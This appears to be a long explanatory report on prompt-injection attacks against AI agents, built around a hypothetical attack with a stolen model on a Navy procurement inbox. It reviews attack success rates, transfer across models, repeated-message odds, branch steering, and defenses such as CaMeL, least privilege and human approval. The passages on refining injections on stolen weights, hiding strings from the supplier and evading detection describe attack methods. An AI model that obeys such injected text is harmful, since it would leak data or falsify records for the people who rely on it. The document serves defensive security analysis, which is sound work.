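*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents PIMiner, a system that keeps a library of attack strategies. Each entry describes a trick, the models and tasks it suits, some examples and when it fails. PIMiner built the library by attacking two small models and two stronger ones, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each new case, it picks up to three strategies, and a Claude model writes an injection and revises it up to ten times.

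Against models it hadn't attacked before, PIMiner succeeded within ten attempts in 61.9% of cases on GPT-5.1 and 76.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, using test cases from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues organized. On AgentDojo cases, the rates were 53.3% and 86.7%. It succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in only one of 21 contest cases and one of 30 AgentDojo cases. These figures are rough because there were so few cases. For example, the 13 successes in 21 contest cases against GPT-5.1 could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 41% to 79%.

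After every attempt, PIMiner received the agent's final answer and whether the attack had worked. An outsider who emails a Navy depot would get neither, so these rates don't show how often a first message to an unfamiliar agent would succeed. Removing the library and PIMiner's notes on other cases lowered the success rate by 18 to 20 percentage points. The remaining successes came from a capable model revising its own attempts.

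The other paper, *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), comes partly from the same group, so it isn't independent confirmation. The researchers trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning against a series of increasingly robust OpenAI models, ending with GPT-5.6-Terra. Training directly against Terra had failed because the attacker had too few early successes. The finished attacker hijacked Terra in 18.3% of single attempts. The researchers then tested it on six models it had never trained against, using AgentDyn, a benchmark with tasks involving the code-sharing site GitHub, online shopping and daily life.

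| Target model | Handwritten text, one attempt | Trained attacker, one attempt | Trained attacker, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD, a training defense | 3.6% | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0% | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0% | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0% | 6.6% | 21.8% |

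The one-attempt column is stronger evidence of transfer than PIMiner's results, because the attacker got no feedback from these models. The attacker did better on three of the six models than on the one it had trained against, which fits the finding that attacks on robust models also work on weaker ones. Starting from a weak target helped much less. An attacker that moved straight from the small GPT-5-nano to Terra succeeded in only 0.9% of attempts.

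These results also have limits. The attacker model knew the user's task each time and wrote an injection for it. It had trained only on the GitHub tasks, and its success rate against GPT-6-Luna fell from 48.2% on those tasks to 2.4% in the online shops. None of the six targets was a Claude model. When Yin and colleagues tested the attacker on AgentDojo, it succeeded against Terra in 57.1% of attempts on Slack but only 3.4% in the simulated office, the setting closest to the depot's inbox.

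### If the supplier updates the model

Suppliers replace their models every few months, so the depot may have moved to a newer version by the time the bid arrives. In the most useful test of this, Yin and colleagues trained their attacker further against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 until it succeeded in 61.9% of attempts, then used it against version 1.3, which Meta had described as more resistant to injections. It still succeeded in 45.4% of attempts. Again, the attacker wrote new texts, so the test doesn't show how many of the old ones would still have worked.

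Evidence on fixed strings comes from small models. Pasquini and colleagues report that their strings continued to work after further training of the target model. Yang and colleagues found that during training meant to stop injections, a string's chance of success often dropped from one saved version of the model to the next, but a few more search steps usually restored it. An attacker with an outdated copy can't run those steps on the new weights. They could try the string on the new version through a paid account, but the provider might see it.

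A supplier that obtained the attacker's strings could also train its model to resist them. Yang and colleagues trained a defended model further on successful strings from 30 tasks, then repeated their attack on 20 others. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 50%. Training on strings from ordinary GCG, most of which hadn't worked, lowered it only to 85%. The attacker therefore has good reason to keep the best strings private until they are needed.

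### What an exact copy is worth

If strings optimized on one model family work poorly on others, an exact copy would be valuable, because an attacker targeting GPT-5 couldn't rely on an open model to develop them. But an ordinary customer can also refine strings on the same model, unless the government runs a version that outsiders can't buy.

The Muse Spark test gives a rough estimate of how much practicing on the target model helps. An attacker trained on another company's model succeeded against Muse Spark in 14.2% of attempts, and further training against Muse Spark itself raised this to 61.9%. All of that training used only queries, which a paying customer can make as well as a thief, so the gain doesn't measure what having the weights adds. The 14.2% rate also shows that an attacker with no access to the target for practice can still succeed sometimes.

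No public study has optimized injections on a stolen frontier model and tried them on the original, so the rest is inference. An exact copy removes the gap between model families, which was the biggest obstacle in the tests by Hofer and colleagues. An attacker could still guess wrong about the depot's template, tools or filters. If the thief compressed the weights to smuggle them out, the copy will also differ slightly from the original, and none of these experiments tests a string from a compressed copy on the full model.

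### Sending more than one message

An attacker who can't be sure of a single message might send several. If each had an independent 4.7% chance of hijacking the agent, the average for universal injections on GPT-5, 20 messages would succeed at least once with probability

$$1-(1-0.047)^{20}\approx 0.62$$

The real figure is probably much lower because, as with Claude Opus 4.5, the attempts aren't independent. Hofer and colleagues made 24 attempts on each pair of user task and attacker's goal. If those attempts had been independent, they would have hijacked GPT-5 at least once on about 69% of the pairs, but Hofer and colleagues measured 30%.

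Suppose that a share $v$ of situations is vulnerable and the rest never are. If the average success rate is $p$, the rate within the vulnerable share is $p/v$, and $k$ messages succeed with probability

$$v\left[1-\left(1-\frac{p}{v}\right)^{k}\right]$$

With $v=0.30$ and $p=0.047$, 20 messages would succeed about 29% of the time, less than half of the first estimate. More messages would hardly help, because the success rate can't exceed 30%. Situations don't divide so neatly into vulnerable and safe, but newer models show a similar gap. Against GPT-5.6-Terra, Yin and colleagues succeeded in 18.3% of single attempts. If attempts were independent, at least one in ten would succeed 87% of the time, but the measured rate was 45.0%.

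Yang and colleagues estimate that their universal string would almost certainly work at least once in five different tasks, assuming that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. Their calculation is right if each task is drawn at random from the same collection, but too optimistic for an office whose staff ask similar questions every day. Resending the same text to the same agent for the same task improves the odds even less, because only the random choice of tokens changes. Varying the text helps more, as long as the new version uses a different trick.

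Each message also gives the depot another chance to notice the attack. If staff or a filter had an assumed 5% chance of spotting each one, they would have about a 64% chance of catching at least one of 20. That figure also treats the messages as independent, but one discovery could expose the rest, because the depot could search its mail for similar text and send what it found to the supplier. A front company that submitted 20 bids for the same pumps would attract attention even if nobody read the appendices. The service would do better to test the paragraph repeatedly on the copy, find which of the officer's likely requests it fails on, and rewrite it before the deadline.

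## What protects an agent even when the model is fooled?

The intelligence service can keep rewriting its paragraph until it works on the stolen copy of the model, so the depot should plan for its own model to obey the paragraph. Limits in the surrounding software can still prevent much of the harm, because they apply to whatever the model tries to do.

The case for such limits goes back to Kerckhoffs's principle. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Its security should rest on a short key that an army can change quickly. Model weights would make a poor key, because every customer of a model relies on the same weights and a developer can't quickly train new ones after a theft. An office that follows the principle therefore assumes that the adversary has the weights and can push the probability of a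 harmful tool call close to 1. Under this standard, a protection must still work when the model is certain to make that call. Trained resistance and filters don't meet the standard, because they work by keeping the probability low.

### Writing the plan before reading the mail

In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models, so that the one with access to tools never reads outside text. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues developed the idea into Google DeepMind's CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL's parts work together.

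1. A planning model receives the user's request and a description of the tools. From these alone, it writes the whole task as a short program.
2. A quarantined model reads the outside text. It has no tools and can only return values that the program asks for, such as a price.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It makes the tool calls, stores the values and records where each one came from.

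Suppose the contracting officer asks the depot's agent to log today's bids and confirm receipt. The planning model might write something like this:

```
for message in read_new_mail():
    bid = ask_reader(message, "supplier, price, delivery date")
    record_bid(bid)
    send_receipt(message.sender)
```

The front company's appendix may contain an instruction to forward every rival bid. The quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can only return a false supplier name, price or date. The program has no step that forwards bids, and the appendix cannot add one. The planning model never sees the false value because the interpreter handles it as a variable named "bid".

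Security researchers call this property control-flow integrity. Outside text can't add a tool call to the plan, however well an attacker has optimized the text. Even if the service found a string that fooled the quarantined model every time, it still wouldn't get the bids forwarded.

### Tracking where each value came from

An injection can still change the values that go into a planned tool call. If the plan includes an email, the attacker may be able to alter its contents or its recipient. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. When the program combines two values $a$ and $b$ into a new value $c$, the labels combine as well:

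$$\text{sources}(c)=\text{sources}(a)\cup\text{sources}(b),\qquad \text{readers}(c)=\text{readers}(a)\cap\text{readers}(b)$$

If the officer and the front company may read the front company's bid, and the officer and a rival may read the rival's bid, then only the officer may read a comparison of the two. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a short function, called a policy, that allows or blocks the call. A suitable policy would block an email sending the comparison to the front company, even if an injection had put the company's address in the recipient field.

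This technique, called information-flow control, is decades older than language models. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) applies it in a more flexible system called FIDES, whose planning model chooses one action at a time. FIDES shows the planner a tool's result unless the result would make the conversation less trustworthy or more secret. In that case, it stores the result in a variable that the planner can use without reading.

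The tracking has to be complete, but *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a gap in how CaMeL handles conditional statements. Suppose a program sets a variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" if a secret bank balance is below some threshold. If the balance is higher, the program skips the change and CaMeL leaves the variable labeled as public, even though its value reveals that the balance isn't below the threshold. The code that retries failed programs is also outside CaMeL's label tracking, so repeated attempts could leak a whole secret one bit at a time. An outsider can't write the program, so an attacker could exploit the gap only if the plan happened to contain such code. Garby and colleagues closed the gap by designing a small programming language, with a computer-checked proof that its tracking is correct.

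CaMeL's policies also look at one tool call at a time, as it happens. Nikolaou and colleagues, some of whom work at Norway's defense research establishment, added a check of the whole plan before it runs. One of their rules concerns an agent that can cut a suspicious computer off from the network:

$$\mathbf{A}\big[\neg\,\text{isolate}\;\mathbf{U}\;\text{confirm}\big]$$

This means that on every path through the plan, the agent isolates a computer only after confirming that it is the right one. If a plan breaks the rule, the program reports the path that breaks it, and the planning model tries again. The depot could similarly require the agent to confirm a withdrawal before changing a rival's record. The check treats loops cautiously, so it will sometimes reject a safe plan.

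### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with its policies on and off, and compared it with Randori, an agent they built in their own language.

| System | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
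| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

The completion rates come from only 16 tasks, each run three times, so the margins of error range from about 19 to 27 percentage points. The drop from about 70% to 37.5% is still large. Many of the tasks require the agent to act on something it has read, such as paying a bill from a file, and the strict policies forbid that. Randori avoids this problem by letting the planning model approve particular uses of outside data before it sees any.

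In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call or file that the user's task would never involve. Writing the plan first should defeat those attacks without any labels. But CaMeL with its policies off failed on two of them, both involving a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model had written a program with a step for every tool, which let whoever wrote the file choose which ones to use. Randori's two failures came from a similar task. The user asked the agent to make the payment described in a text file, but the attacker had replaced the file, so no label could distinguish the resulting payment from a real one.

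The wording of the request therefore matters a great deal. If the officer told the agent to deal with today's mail, it might write a plan that let every sender choose which tools the agent uses. A request to log the bids and confirm receipt avoids this problem. Because the inbox needs the same work every morning, the depot could have someone check the plan once and then reuse it.

Stronger models seem to lose less by planning in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on tasks involving industrial equipment, with CaMeL's policies off. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points on the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures came from tasks where the agent discovered partway through that it needed another step, which an ordinary agent would have added.

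### When one agent gives orders to another

Protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't protect a group of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinator passed work to a database agent and a messaging agent, all three using CaMeL. The user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address as well.

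The database agent and the coordinator kept to their plans, but the coordinator included the summary, hidden instruction and all, in its order to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats the coordinator as its user, so its planning model read the instruction as part of a trusted request and added the email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that it can happen in any hierarchy of agents with a tool that returns untrusted text, if the agents are flexible enough to act on each other's results.

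The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two separate channels for messages to each other. Orders go through one, and anything that came from a tool goes through the other, which the receiving agent's planning model can't see. The interpreter refuses to run an order that depends on a tool's output. Across 949 attacks per model, the average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeLs used boundary laundering. Multi-CaMeL reduced the share of equipment tasks completed by only 3.2 percentage points on average.

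The attacks were standard and not tuned to the defense, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL. The argument for multi-CaMeL therefore rests on its design more than on these rates. The design covers only agents arranged in a tree, where each takes instructions from one parent. The Pentagon describes Agent Network as interoperable, so its agents may communicate freely or share a memory, and nobody has yet shown how to extend the guarantee to agents that do.

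### Simpler designs

Many offices could get some of this protection without building a system like CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent for a limited job. All six follow the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

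| Pattern | How the depot could use it | What an injection could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a short list of fixed actions, such as filing a message as a bid or a question, and never sees the results | Trigger any action on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its list of tool calls before it opens any mail | Change what goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each bid and returns only a few numbers or a yes or no | Misreport the bid that contains it |
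| Dual LLM | One model uses the tools, and another without tools reads the mail | Falsify the text that the reading model produces |
| Code, then execute | The agent writes a full program first, as in CaMeL | Falsify values and choose among steps already in the program |
| Context minimization | The agent turns a supplier's question into a database lookup, then deletes the email before it writes a reply | Choose which lookup the agent makes |

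Each pattern makes the agent less general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this is unavoidable, because they doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees.

Map-reduce suits the depot particularly well. If a separate model reads each bid and ordinary software sorts the prices and delivery dates into a table, the front company's appendix can't affect how the table describes a rival's pump. The front company can get false figures entered for its own pump, but it could have put false figures in its bid anyway.

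### Fewer permissions

An office can also give the agent only the permissions its task requires, a rule known as least privilege. The depot's agent can leak a rival's bid only if it can both search the contract files and send something out, so the depot could split the work between two agents. One would answer the mail without access to the contract files, and the other would compare bids without any way to send messages or open links. Neither agent should treat text from the other as instructions.

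Ordinary permission systems check whether an agent may read a file and whether it may send an email, but not whether it may do one after the other. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a system that records what an agent has done and blocks forbidden combinations of actions. Each agent's scope sets the resources it may use, the types of action it may take, the classes of data it may handle and the combinations of actions it may not carry out. When one agent hands work to another, the second may do only what both scopes allow, and it must respect the prohibitions in both. For example, if the first may read and send mail and the second may read mail and edit records, the second may only read mail while it does that work.

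Each agent in the chain can therefore have no more permissions than the one before it, and it inherits all earlier prohibitions along with any new ones. An attacker who takes over an agent far down the chain gets no more power than that agent had.

Muruaga's test comes close to what Kerckhoffs's principle requires. He inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, after its first legitimate call, to imitate a model that always obeys the attacker. Without the added limits, data theft succeeded in 75% to 100% of AgentDojo cases, depending on the workplace, but it never succeeded with them. The limits also cut the success rate of deletion and other destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of manipulation of records or transactions from 90.5% to 12.1%. They also reduced the share of tasks the agents completed by 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points, depending on the settings.

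The remaining attacks used actions that looked relevant to the user's task. For example, if the task is to pay a bill, the system permits a payment without checking the account number. Muruaga also works alone and tested his own system, so independent tests might produce less favorable results.

### Asking a person first

An office can require a person to approve an action before the agent carries it out, but this works only if the software enforces the requirement. Muruaga points out that an instruction in the prompt to always ask before deleting isn't a real safeguard, since an injection can override it.

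People also approve requests without reading them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded staff may approve unsafe actions, and that even an attentive user could miss data hidden in an email as non-printing characters. Suppose the depot's agent asks for approval 200 times a day and the front company attacks once a year. Over 250 working days, the officer would see 50,000 requests, only one of them malicious. If the agent asked only before recording a withdrawal or changing a deadline, perhaps three times a week, the malicious request would be one of about 150, and the officer would be much more likely to notice it.

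The officer should see the tool call itself, with its recipient, attachments and amounts, because a hijacked agent could describe it misleadingly. Approval also helps more when the officer can check another source. For a withdrawal, the officer could phone the supplier at the number in its government registration rather than the one in the email.

### The procurement agent with these limits

The depot could combine several of these measures.

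| Harm | What would stop it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent mails rival bids to the attacker | No single agent can both read the contract files and send mail | Staff later give one agent both permissions for convenience |
| Suppliers get a phishing link from a Navy address | Software sends receipts from a fixed template without links | The attacker can cause extra receipts |
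| Data leaves in the address of a web request | The agent can open only pages on an approved list | An attacker takes over a page on the list |
| The agent marks a rival's bid as withdrawn | Someone phones the supplier before the record changes | The person approves without phoning |
| The summary runs down a rival's pump | A separate model reads each bid and fills in fixed fields | The officer also asks for a written comparison |
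| The summary flatters the front company | Nothing in the software | The officer believes it |

None of these measures depends on keeping the model's weights secret. The first four use ordinary permissions, templates, lists and phone calls, so they don't need CaMeL.

### Slanted summaries

The last two harms in the table are harder to stop because the agent is supposed to write summaries, and writing a false one doesn't exceed its permissions. CaMeL's labels can keep a summary from people who shouldn't read it, but they don't show whether it is true. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the same limit in an email assistant whose reading model has no access to the tools. That model can still write whatever the attacker wants, including another injection aimed at the user's coworkers.

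Fixed fields work for prices and dates. They work less well when the officer wants to know which supplier seems more dependable, because the model then has to read several bids together and put its judgment into words. An injection in one bid can affect everything the model writes about the others. Source labels might help if the software showed them to the officer. A sentence about a rival's poor reliability would look suspicious if it were labeled as coming from the front company's appendix. But labels can't help if the model has read all the bids at once, because every sentence would then be labeled with all of them.

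For an important purchase, the officer would still have to read the bids that the summary rejects.

### Open-ended browsing

An agent that works through a screen has trouble planning ahead because it can't know what the next page will look like. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents by having the planning model prepare for many possibilities in advance. A plan for using a computer had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with an average of about 5 and 4 for an AgentDojo task. Roughly half the steps in a computer-use plan were fallbacks that a given run never reached. On OSWorld, a set of realistic computer tasks, the system kept at most 57% of the performance that frontier models achieve without it. That figure allows for several independent attempts at each task, which a real office wouldn't always have.

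Those branches give an attacker more choices to manipulate. The attacker can't add a step to the plan, but can trick the quarantined model into choosing the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one example, the plan includes a step for closing cookie notices, and the attacker disguises an advertisement as one. The agent clicks on it and ends up on the attacker's site.

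A stolen copy would help with branch steering. Foerster and colleagues assume the attacker can roughly predict the plan, which someone with the planning model could do by running it on likely requests and seeing which branches it tends to write. They also used gradients to change the pixels of an advertisement so that the quarantined model mistook it for whatever the agent was looking for. This requires the weights of that model or a similar one. Checking the result with a different model makes the attack harder, but they designed the altered advertisement to look consistent to the second model too.

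*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents a defense called COBRA, which checks the agent's requests as they leave the computer. With an approved map of a website, COBRA can allow one operation on the site and forbid another. The paper leaves open how COBRA could check the meaning of free text or the hidden effects of a request that looks valid. If the depot's agent only has to look up suppliers in a government register, a fixed tool for that lookup would avoid most of these difficulties.

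### What agencies advise and do

On May 1, 2026, the American civilian cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) joined the NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom in releasing guidance on AI agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) covers risks from excessive privileges, poor configuration, unexpected behavior, connections between systems and unclear accountability. The agencies recommend never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In a passage quoted by TinyFish, they also urge organizations to favor "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices mature.

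The Pentagon has gone well beyond that advice, even though the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, helped write it. GenAI.mil handles sensitive unclassified data, and Agent Network is meant for commanders in battle.

According to the law firm Reed Smith, the controls in the guidance include a registry of approved outside tools, gradual increases in an agent's access, human involvement for riskier systems, and a rule that several agents must agree before a consequential action. The agreement rule would do little if all the agents ran on the stolen model, because a string that fooled one would probably fool the others. Agents built on different model families would be a better check, though the attacks on unfamiliar models described earlier show that readable injections sometimes work across families. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added advice on live monitoring,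 logging and ways to halt an agent.

In January, NIST, the American standards institute, asked for comments on securing agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that the most common request, made by Amazon and Microsoft among others, was to extend existing security frameworks to agents instead of creating a separate one. This approach fits the evidence for least privilege, which security staff already know how to apply, but ordinary access rules would still need to cover combinations of actions.

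Officials disagree about how much human supervision is practical. MeriTalk (2026) reports that at an event in Washington on October 21, Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer of Customs and Border Protection, said that a human "has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Agriculture Department, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He wanted agents to do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring, and said he wouldn't give an agent his own access rights.

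Rojas's approach makes sense for actions that staff can reverse, such as filing a message in the wrong folder. But monitoring can't bring back a document that has left the network, and Phogat's agency wants to keep its law enforcement data inside. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would address much of Phogat's concern without the staff that Rojas says agencies lack. A third speaker, Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal, recommended putting controls outside the model and giving staff a "kill switch" to stop an agent.

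### After a confirmed theft

If a supplier confirms that someone has stolen its model, an agency should stop relying on that model's published resistance to injections. It should immediately separate access to private data from any way of sending data out, and require approval for actions it can't undo. Agents that don't need that combination of access or take irreversible actions could keep running.

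Switching to a model from another family would probably defeat injections made of random-looking tokens and weaken many readable ones. A newer version of the stolen model may help much less, because Yin and colleagues' attacker kept most of its success after Meta updated Muse Spark. The agency should ask the supplier how much the replacement differs from the stolen version and whether anyone has tested it against attacks developed on that version.

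The agency would also need to check what its agents have done since the likely date of the theft. Its logs may show unexpected emails or changes to records. They probably wouldn't show that a summary was slanted, so staff would have to reread the original documents behind the most important decisions. An agency that hasn't kept those documents or a record of what its agents read would have no way to check the summaries.
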